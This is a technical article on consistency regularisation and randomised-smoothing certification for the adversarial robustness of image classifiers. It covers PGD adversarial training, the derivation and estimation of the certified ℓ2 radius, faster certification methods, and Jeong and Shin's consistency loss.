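# Consistency regularisation for certified and empirical adversarial robustness of classifiers

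## Adversarial perturbations and the idea of consistent predictions

Consistency regularisation trains a classifier to give the same prediction on an input and on slightly altered copies of it. It adds a term to the training loss, the consistency penalty, which grows as those predictions differ. Researchers first used such penalties to learn from unlabelled data, and later to protect classifiers against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input that an attacker chooses to make the classifier answer wrongly.

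Work on adversarial perturbations has two branches. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jeong and Shin, 2020) penalises disagreement between copies of an image with random noise added. A voting procedure then turns the resulting stability into a provable guarantee of robustness. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Tack, Yu and colleagues, 2021) penalises disagreement between copies that an attack has altered. Test results support the robustness of these classifiers, but there is no proof of it.

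### Classifiers and small perturbations

An image classifier takes a list x of pixel values and returns a probability for each of K classes. The neural network first computes one score zₖ per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). F(x) denotes this vector of probabilities, and f(x) denotes the class with the highest probability, which is the classifier's answer.

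Most experiments in this field use one of three collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet is far larger, with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million images. Older experiments often use MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs with an adversarial perturbation. They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make a network return a wrong label of their choice. For two small networks trained on MNIST, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, caused the networks to misclassify every training image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is a larger change, but it produced an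 error rate of 0% in both networks, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 produced error rates of only 5% and 4.3%. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size. Theoretical work on the phenomenon continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Calling a change "small" requires a measure of size. Let δ be the list of changes to the pixel values. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives the usual definitions: the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among its entries. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker may use, so ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

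On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), each stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may raise or lower every one of them by up to 8, about 3% of the range. A robustness figure means little without both the norm and the budget, because a perturbation can be within budget in one norm and over it in another. Shifting every value by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, well over an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Yet an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows the attacker to move a single value by half its range, far more than 8/255.

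*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum, w·x, the basic operation inside a network, to explain why such small changes have an effect. A perturbation δ changes the sum by w·δ. An attacker who knows the weights can give each δᵢ the size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, so that every term in w·δ is positive. The total change is then εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights. With ε = 8/255 and n = 3,072, this is about 96m. If the signs were chosen at random, the terms would mostly cancel, and the typical change would be about 1.7m for weights of similar size.

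Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for many small pixel changes to add up to a large change in the output. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST images.

### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Training requires a measure of how far a prediction q is from a target p. The standard measure is cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ pₖ ln qₖ. When the target is a label, p is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, so the cross-entropy is −ln of the probability the network gave to the correct class. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), is zero exactly when p and q are the same.

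Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs returns p = (0.9, 0.1) on a clean photograph and q = (0.6, 0.4) on a perturbed copy. Then:

- cross-entropy: −0.9 ln 0.6 − 0.1 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.551
- KL divergence: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226

The difference, 0.325, is the entropy of p, the uncertainty already present in the clean prediction. *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles* (Bachman, Alsharif and Precup, 2014) uses this identity in one of the earliest consistency penalties. A KL penalty is zero whenever the two predictions match, even if both are (0.5, 0.5), whereas a cross-entropy penalty is zero only if they are also certain. Minimising cross-entropy therefore encourages confidence as well as agreement, unless the training procedure holds p fixed. KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments, and KL(q‖p) is 0.311 in this example.

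### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss, usually cross-entropy. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the allowed perturbation that increases the loss most, while the trainer solves the outer minimisation by finding weights that keep the loss small even under that perturbation. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD runs as follows.

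1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its sign shows, for each value, whether an increase or a decrease raises the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever the total change now exceeds ε, cut it back to ε.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

An ordinary training step then updates the weights on the perturbed image, and the attack starts afresh the next time that image comes up. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. Adversarial training is slow because each update of the weights then needs seven extra gradient computations. Their network reached a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps (PGD-20). A network trained only on unperturbed images had a higher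 clean accuracy, 95.2%. Many later papers report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which scores a classifier by the worst case over all four attacks.

### Certified and empirical robustness

The 45.8% is an empirical result, the share of images the network classified correctly under one particular attack. The same network scored 56.1% against the one-step attack and 50.0% against seven steps of PGD. Each stronger attack found perturbations that the weaker one had missed, and an even stronger attack might lower the accuracy further.

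Mądry and colleagues had evidence that PGD finds perturbations close to the worst case. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around an image, the final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated, more damaging perturbations might exist. A network can also cause gradient-based attacks to fail while remaining vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which is known as gradient masking.

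Certified robustness is a proof that no perturbation of a given input within a stated distance changes the classifier's answer. Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, explain that an attack gives a lower bound on the worst possible loss by finding a bad perturbation, while a certification method computes an upper bound. True robust accuracy is therefore at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy measured under attack. A certificate covers every attack method, including those not yet invented, but only within its own norm and distance. The certificate that Jeong and Shin use comes from voting over noisy copies of the input, applies to the ℓ2 norm, and has a small stated probability of error.

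### The consistency penalty

In its simplest form, training with a consistency penalty minimises

L(F(x), y) + β · D(F(x₁), F(x₂))

where x₁ and x₂ are two versions of the same input, D measures how far the two predictions disagree, and the consistency weight β sets the strength of the penalty. Three choices define a method. The designer decides which versions to compare (a clean input with a perturbed one, or two perturbed ones), how to pick the perturbation (at random or by attack), and which measure to use for D.

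The idea developed in semi-supervised learning, where only a few of the training inputs have labels. The penalty suits that setting because D compares two predictions and needs no label. *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen, 2016) passed each image through the network four or five times, under random transformations and random changes inside the network, and penalised the squared difference between every pair of predictions. With 100 labelled MNIST digits, the penalty cut the test error from 5.44% to 0.76%. *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Laine and Aila, 2016) used only two passes. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, its network had a test error of 12.36%, compared with 34.85% for training on the labelled images alone.

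Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, applied the idea to robustness against JPEG compression, resizing and cropping rather than against an attacker. Stability training compares the clean image with a copy carrying Gaussian noise, but applies the label loss only to the clean image. They chose this because training directly on noisy images had made an image-ranking network underfit, reducing its score from 7,312 to 5,065 at the higher of two noise levels. On ImageNet, stability training barely changed accuracy on the original images (77.9% against 77.8%) and raised accuracy on heavily compressed ones from 61.1% to 67.9%. They call their measure of the difference between clean and noisy predictions a KL divergence, but the formula they print is a cross-entropy. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable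 Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, compared the method with ordinary data augmentation on ImageNet, including tests on adversarial examples. Stability training did at least as well for specific transformations and improved robustness more consistently on distortions absent from training.

In *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), Miyato, Maeda and colleagues replaced the random perturbation with an attack. It drives the prediction away from the network's own prediction on the clean input, rather than from the correct label as a standard attack does, so it too works without labels. The divergence between F(x) and F(x + r) has its minimum, zero, at r = 0, so the gradient there is zero and gives no direction for the attack. For small r the divergence is roughly ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, and the most damaging r lies along the eigenvector of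 H with the largest eigenvalue. A single gradient, taken at a tiny random offset from x, estimated that direction well enough, and two or four rounds brought no improvement. Training with this attack penalises the largest eigenvalue of H, while training with random perturbations penalises the sum of all the eigenvalues and so spreads the penalty over directions in which the network may already be stable.

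With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, consistency training with random perturbations gave a test error of 18.56%, compared with 14.87% for adversarial perturbations. These are errors on clean images, since Miyato and colleagues mainly wanted accuracy from few labels. The gap can be much wider under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on labelled images with two kinds of random noise, and the fast gradient sign method still fooled them on 86.2% and 90.4% of images. Adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%. That experiment involved no consistency penalty, but it also found random noise less effective than adversarial perturbations. Jeong and Shin's method still uses random noise because its guarantee depends on how the classifier behaves under noise.

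| Method | Versions compared | Perturbation | Measure of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sajjadi and colleagues | Several perturbed copies, in pairs | Random | Squared difference |
| Laine and Aila | Two perturbed copies | Random | Squared difference |
| Zheng and colleagues | Clean and perturbed | Random | Cross-entropy |
| Miyato and colleagues | Clean and perturbed | Attack | KL divergence |
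| Jeong and Shin | Noisy copies and their average prediction | Random | Cross-entropy |
| Tack and colleagues | Two augmented copies, each attacked | Attack | Jensen–Shannon divergence |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence in the last row is a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. It averages the KL divergences of the two predictions from their midpoint.

### Why agreement is not correctness

A classifier that predicts "cat" for every image with full confidence has a consistency penalty of zero under every method in the table, and no attack can change its prediction. However, it misclassifies 90% of the images in CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common.

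Whether the constant classifier counts as robust depends on the definition. Anderson and colleagues define an adversarial example as a nearby input that receives a different prediction, f(x) ≠ f(x′), so the constant classifier has none. Mądry and colleagues use a loss that compares the prediction with the correct label, and the constant classifier performs very poorly on it. Robust accuracy and certified accuracy both follow this stricter standard, since they count an input only if its prediction is stable and correct.

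Real training runs do collapse to trivial solutions. Sajjadi and colleagues warn that agreement alone allows this, and they add a second term that pushes each prediction towards a single class. A classifier that always predicts the same class still satisfies both terms, so only labelled examples can rule it out. Laine and Aila raised the weight of their consistency penalty slowly from zero over the first 80 passes through the data, because they found that a faster increase easily left the network stuck in a useless solution. Collapse also occurs without a consistency penalty. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks learned to predict one fixed class, although ordinary training would have made them accurate.

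The label loss therefore prevents the network from giving the same answer for every image, and β sets the relative weight of this loss. As β grows, a disagreement between predictions adds more to the total loss relative to a mistake, and at some point the easiest way to lower the total is to be consistently wrong on the harder images.

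## Certifying a classifier by voting over noisy copies

Jeong and Shin build on randomised smoothing, a certification method that replaces a network's single answer with a vote over many noisy copies of the input. A small perturbation can flip the network's answer at one point, but the vote changes slowly because the copies form a wide cloud, and moving its centre a little leaves most of the cloud where it was.

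Let f be the base classifier, the trained network that casts the votes, and let η be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added independently to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f returns most often under this noise:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + η) = c)

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise at σ = 0.5 typically has an ℓ2 norm of about 28 (0.5 × √3072), while certified radii at this noise level stay below 2.

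Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee for such a vote, and Li and colleagues improved it, but both results understated how far an input could be moved without changing the vote's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote probabilities alone. Its theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it applies to networks of any size or design. At the time, exact verification methods could not handle networks with more than about 100,000 activations, and smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet.

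### The certified radius

Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations: Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Suppose that under noise the base classifier returns its most frequent answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is below

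R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The runner-up cannot have a probability above 1 − p_A, and Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p). Substituting gives a simpler radius that needs only one probability:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

This version is never larger than the first and is positive only when p_A exceeds 1/2. The two agree when the runner-up takes all the remaining votes, but they can differ widely when many classes split those votes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, the first formula gives 0.38 and the second 0.13. Most papers use the second anyway, because it is easier to estimate. Cohen and colleagues also observed that the votes the winner loses usually go to a single runner-up.

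### Why the answer cannot change sooner

Suppose an attacker shifts the input x by a perturbation δ of length r. We know only that the base classifier returns class A for a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. The proof finds the smallest share of noisy copies of x + δ that any such classifier could assign to class A.

1. At any point z, divide the density of the moved cloud by the density of the original one. For two Gaussians with the same σ, the ratio is exp(δ·z/σ² + a constant). It rises steadily in the direction of δ and does not vary in any direction perpendicular to δ.
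2. The base classifier that loses the most votes for class A returns A only where this ratio is low, at points that become relatively rare after the move. The ratio depends only on position along δ, so these points form a half-space, the region behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of hypothesis testing, establishes that no other region with the same original share can do worse.
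3. For the half-space to hold a share p_A of the original cloud, its boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The attacker moves the centre r closer to the boundary, which leaves class A with a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).
4. Class A keeps its majority as long as this share exceeds 1/2, which means as long as r < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.989, class A keeps at least 90% of the votes under a perturbation of norm 0.5, and at least 61% under one of norm 1.0. The guaranteed share falls to 50% at a norm of about 1.15. In the version with two probabilities, by the same argument, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Setting this equal to the lowest possible share for class A and solving for r gives the first formula.

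Cohen and colleagues call their radius "tight" because, for any perturbation longer than R, there is some base classifier with the same p_A and p_B at x whose smoothed answer changes. The half-space in the proof provides one. Nobody can therefore prove a larger radius from those two probabilities alone, but an attack just beyond R may still fail against a particular network.

Smoothing leaves a linear classifier with two classes unchanged, and R equals the exact distance to its decision boundary. Cohen and colleagues also construct a case where R is far smaller than the true radius. The input is a single number x, with σ = 1, and the base classifier returns "dog" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "cat" everywhere else. At x = 0, "cat" receives 54% of the votes, so the certified radius is 0.1. Moving away from 0 in either direction only adds votes for "cat", so the smoothed classifier returns "cat"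 for every input and its true radius is infinite.

### From the theorem to a procedure

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, using the following procedure for each input.

1. Classify n₀ = 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify n = 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
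3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, using the Clopper–Pearson method with α = 0.001. The bound is the value of p_A at which a count this high or higher would occur with probability exactly α.
4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because a class can lead the first 100 votes partly by luck, and counting those votes again would inflate its estimated probability. If the first step picks the wrong class, the lower bound on that class's probability will normally fall below 1/2 and the procedure will abstain. The probability that the procedure returns an invalid radius is at most 0.001.

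If σ = 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 votes go to one class, the observed share is 0.99 and the lower bound is about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) ≈ 2.29, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29 ≈ 1.15.

Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the true p_A might be slightly below 1, because the sample could have missed the few dissenting copies by chance. The lower bound is α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of that is about 3.81. No input can therefore receive a radius above 3.81σ, which is 1.9 at σ = 0.5. More votes raise this cap slowly, from 2.46σ with 1,000 votes to 3.20σ with 10,000 and 4.35σ with a million.

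The cap explains why, in published plots, certified accuracy declines gradually with radius and then drops abruptly to zero. Images with unanimous or nearly unanimous votes all receive radii just below the cap, although their true radii may be far larger, and no image can be certified beyond it. The position of the drop depends on the number of votes and on σ, not on the distance at which attacks start to work.

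The error probability α applies to each image separately, so a few of the radii in a large test may be invalid. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy and derive a correction. For the 500 ImageNet images they certified, it would lower a reported accuracy by about one percentage point for 99.9% confidence in the result. They omit the correction, as later papers generally do.

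### Choosing the noise level

For a given p_A, the radius grows in proportion to σ. More noise also hides more of the image, so p_A falls and the smoothed classifier makes more mistakes. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10, using a 110-layer network trained at the noise level used in the vote. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at radii from 0 to 1.5, and the cap calculated above. At radius 0, certified accuracy is the share of images that the procedure classified correctly without abstaining.

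| σ | Cap | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

No single noise level is best at every radius. Raising σ from 0.12 to 1.00 lowers accuracy at radius 0 by 36 points but makes it possible to certify 14% of images at radius 1.5. The same pattern holds on ImageNet. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier reached 67% accuracy at radius 0 and 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.00, it reached only 44% at radius 0 but certified 12% of images at radius 3. For scale, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1 can change 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels each.

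Classifiers can tolerate more noise on larger images. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise. A classifier that works with noise of standard deviation σ on a small image will therefore work with 2σ on a version with twice the height and width, if it first averages the blocks. Its certified radius doubles, but so does the ℓ2 norm of the same change to every pixel, so the gain is smaller than it seems.

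### What the guarantee leaves out

The certificate covers perturbations measured in the ℓ2 norm. It also implies some protection in the ℓ∞ norm, but over a much smaller distance (calculated in the section on judging certified results). It does not cover rotations, crops or changes of lighting unless they are small in the ℓ2 norm.

A stable answer can also be wrong. If the base classifier classifies a photo of a cat as a dog on 99% of noisy copies, the procedure will certify "dog" with a radius of 1.15, and a user with a new photo has no label to check the answer against.

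The certificate covers only the vote, not the base classifier. Running the base classifier once on each clean image saves time, but an attack may then fool it well inside the certified radius.

The classifier g is defined by exact probabilities, but a deployed system has to estimate them from a finite number of votes. For everyday predictions, Cohen and colleagues use a procedure that takes fewer votes and abstains when the counts for the top two classes are too close. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the procedure with 100 votes took 0.15 seconds per image, reached 65% accuracy and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 votes it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius cannot change g's answer, but may be able to bring the vote so close to a tie that the system abstains most of the time.

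Discarding votes, such as those from noisy copies on which the network is unsure, breaks the guarantee in a less obvious way. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, consider a system that discards nine in ten noisy copies. If one class then wins 90% of the remaining votes, its p_A appears to be 0.9, but only 9% of all the noisy copies both survived the filter and received that label. The proof above applies to the 9%, not the 90%, because the proportion of surviving copies changes as the input moves.

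In Khilji and colleagues' simplest counterexample, with one-dimensional inputs and σ = 1, the filter keeps only copies on which the network's confidence is above 0.9. With the filtered shares, the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at a distance of 0.10. They also found real label changes inside the radii computed this way for a confidence filter that other researchers had released. Counting the discarded copies in the total fixes the problem. It gives a radius of exactly 0.10 in the counterexample and requires no extra runs of the network.

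### The cost of counting votes

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image on a single graphics processor, and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. At that rate, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 42 hours for each noise level. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take more than 1,500 hours, which explains why Cohen and colleagues certified only 500.

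The obvious way to reduce computation is to take fewer votes, but this shrinks the certified radius. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) derived an approximate rule for how much. If most inputs have a p_A above 0.7, the average radius with n votes is about 1 − 1.64z/√n times the average radius with unlimited votes. For α = 0.001, z is about 3.29, and the rule gives 98% of the unlimited-vote radius for 100,000 votes, 95% for 10,000, 83% for 1,000 and 46% for 100.

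Seferis and colleagues checked the rule on LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes an image and a text prompt and writes a reply. They added noise to the image, and a second model labelled each reply as harmful or harmless, which turned the task into a vote between two classes. With 100 votes, the average radius was about half of what 10,000 votes gave, close to the rule's prediction. But the rule underestimates the loss for the most stable inputs. When the vote is unanimous, going from 100,000 votes to 1,000 lowers the cap on the radius from 3.81σ to 2.46σ, a loss of 35%, where the rule predicts about 16%. Using fewer votes therefore reduces large radii proportionally more than small ones.

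Another option is to stop sampling once further votes would barely change the radius. A later paper reports that one such method, by Voráček, cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 seconds to 1.2. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the result with the full number of votes at every radius tested. The guarantee keeps its original form because real votes still determine the radius.

Park and colleagues eliminate sampling at deployment. They train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image. On held-out images they compare its predictions with real votes and choose a margin large enough to cover most of its overestimates. For a new image, the system subtracts this margin from the predicted p_A and puts the result into Cohen and colleagues' formula. On four image datasets, the share of images classified correctly with a positive radius was within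 0.84 percentage points of the share obtained with 10,000 votes. Preparing the surrogate takes more computation than it saves until the system has processed roughly 50,000 to 100,000 inputs.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks from those numbers. The main comparison allowed every method a failure probability of 0.25 instead of the usual 0.001, though Park and colleagues also tested values as low as 0.01. Their failure probability is an average over inputs that resemble the held-out images, which an attacker's inputs need not do, whereas the α of Cohen and colleagues holds for each input separately. The certified radius also applies only to the smoothed classifier, but users receive the surrogate's answer, and the surrogate is an ordinary network with no proof of stability when the input is perturbed.

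### Tighter bounds from the same votes

The simpler formula discards information when several classes share the losing votes. At σ = 0.5, an input with p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.2 gets no certificate from σΦ⁻¹(p_A), but the formula with two probabilities gives a radius of 0.18. That formula needs an upper bound on the probability of every rival class, and all the bounds have to hold at once. The Bonferroni correction, the standard way to ensure this, divides α by the number of classes. On ImageNet, each bound then has to hold with an error probability of one in a million, which makes it much looser.

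*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) reduces this penalty by grouping the classes. A small first sample identifies the leading class and the runner-up, and all the other classes start in a single group. If the group has more votes than the runner-up, the procedure removes classes from it and treats them separately. No class can be more probable than the group that contains it, so an upper bound on the group's probability applies to every class in it. The method usually ends with three to five groups and divides α only among these. It requires no new assumptions about the network and no extra votes. On ImageNet, Delattre and colleagues found that it was a compromise between the simpler formula, which did well at small radii, and the full correction over 1,000 classes, which did well at large ones.

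Their other proposal uses information about the network itself. Cohen and colleagues' theorem is equivalent to saying that Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the input moves. This limit must hold even for base classifiers that switch abruptly from one class to another, like the half-space in the proof. If the base classifier's output probabilities change only gradually, the limit is lower and the certified radius is larger. The gain is greatest for inputs with a low p_A.

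It is hard to prove how gradually a network's output changes. Multiplying a limit for each layer gives a valid bound, but for a 110-layer network trained at σ = 0.5 this bound is about 10 billion, compared with an estimate of 19 from searching near actual images. Delattre and colleagues use the search estimate. A search can miss the steepest point and underestimate the rate of change, which makes the radius too large. They therefore present their radii as approximations, not guarantees. Their estimated certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 came closer to the accuracy they measured under a PGD attack. This suggests that part of the gap between certified and empirical results comes from the proof's conservative assumptions about the base classifier rather than from weak attacks.

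### Replacing the votes with a calculation

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) presents Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, a method intended to calculate the outcome of the vote without holding it.

1. Run the network once on the clean image and compute how its last hidden layer responds to small changes in each pixel.
2. Treat the network up to that layer as linear around the image. Gaussian noise on the pixels then produces approximately Gaussian noise on the class scores, with a mean and covariance that a formula supplies. The method also adds an allowance for uncertainty in the weights of the last layer.
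3. Replace the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over lists of numbers that sum to one. A formula called the Laplace bridge converts the Gaussian parameters into Dirichlet ones.
4. Draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and continue with the confidence bound and the radius as before.

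Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution takes almost no computation compared with running a network. The time per image fell from 9.8 seconds to 0.7 on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, it fell from 691 seconds to 1.4 for one small network. Lin and colleagues also report high certified accuracy for networks trained without noise.

Lin and colleagues describe the guarantee as formal, but the confidence bound in the last step covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. They prove that the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the Gaussian approximation shrinks as the variation in the class scores decreases. However, the certificate does not subtract this error, and their proof does not bound the error of treating the network as linear.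 The linear assumption needs small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a norm of about 28.

Their own results suggest the mismatch is severe. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, for networks trained without noise, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing certified 85.4% of images at radius 0, while counting real votes certified 8.4%. An image counts towards either figure only if its correct class has a p_A above 1/2, and 100,000 real votes determine p_A to within about half a percentage point. If both rows of results describe the same network, as the set-up implies, then for about 77% of the images the calculated lower bound is above the true probability, so the theorem does not support the radius. The method may still be useful as a quick estimate, but it does not certify the smoothed classifier that Cohen and colleagues defined.

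The 8.4% also shows how much a real certificate depends on the base classifier. The theorem holds for any network, but a network trained without noisy images rarely labels them correctly. In the same comparison, training on noisy images raised the figure obtained by counting real votes from 8.4% to 63.4%.

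## Training for a certificate: penalising disagreement between noisy copies

The certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) depends on the base classifier only through p_A, the winning class's share of the votes. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers by adding fresh Gaussian noise to every training image and minimising the usual cross-entropy against the label. This method, called Gaussian training, teaches the network to label noisy images correctly, but its loss never compares two noisy copies of the same image. Jeong and Shin added a penalty for disagreement between such copies. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the penalty raised certified accuracy at radius 1.75 from 3.9% to 21.0% and roughly doubled the training time.

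### Splitting the certified error

Suppose the aim is a certified radius of at least r. The smoothed classifier g can fail on an image x with label y in two ways:

certified error = [g(x) ≠ y] + [g(x) = y and R < r]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The first bracket is the natural error, where the answer is wrong, and the second is the robust error, where the answer is right but the radius is too small. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) had already split the certified error this way in *MACER*, and Jeong and Shin adopted their framework.

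Training with cross-entropy on noisy images reduces the natural error. The robust error is harder to reduce because gradient descent relies on how the error responds to a tiny change in the weights, and R is computed by counting votes. If the classifier labels 87 of 100 noisy copies "cat", a tiny change in the weights will almost always leave the count at 87, so the gradient is zero. With unlimited copies, the share of votes would change smoothly, but only a handful per image are practical during training.

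Jeong and Shin replace the robust error with something larger that training can reduce:

[g(x) = y and R < r] ≤ [R < r] = [σΦ⁻¹(p_A) < r] = [p_A < Φ(r/σ)]

The inequality no longer requires g's label to be correct, so R is now the radius around whatever label g gives. The rest follows from rearranging the formula for the radius. With σ = 0.5 and r = 1, Φ(r/σ) is about 0.977, so the bound is zero once about 97.7% of the noisy copies receive the same label. If the network returns identical probabilities on every copy, p_A is 1 and the bound is zero for every r. Unlike the votes, the probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can push them towards agreement without computing g.

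The bound no longer contains the label, so only the natural-error term trains the network to make its stable predictions correct. A conference reviewer of Jeong and Shin's paper also pointed out that the penalty compares probabilities, while p_A depends only on votes. Predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) differ as probabilities but count as the same vote, so removing the difference would not change p_A. Jeong and Shin argue that predictions which minimise their penalty also minimise the share of dissenting votes. This is true at the minimum, but training that balances the penalty against a label loss does not reach it.

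### The loss and one training step

Let p₁, …, p_m be the network's predictions on m noisy copies of an image, and let p̄ be their average. With H for cross-entropy as before, the loss for one image is

(1/m) Σᵢ [ H(y, pᵢ) + β · H(p̄, pᵢ) ]

The first term is the Gaussian training loss, and the second is the consistency penalty, which compares each noisy prediction with the average. With m = 2, a training step on CIFAR-10 runs as follows.

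1. Take a batch of 256 labelled images, and flip and shift them at random.
2. Add two independent samples of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each image.
3. Run the network on both copies to get p₁ and p₂.
4. Average them: p̄ = (p₁ + p₂)/2.
5. Compute the loss above and update the weights once.

There is no attack and no inner loop. The only extra cost over Gaussian training is the additional noisy copy.

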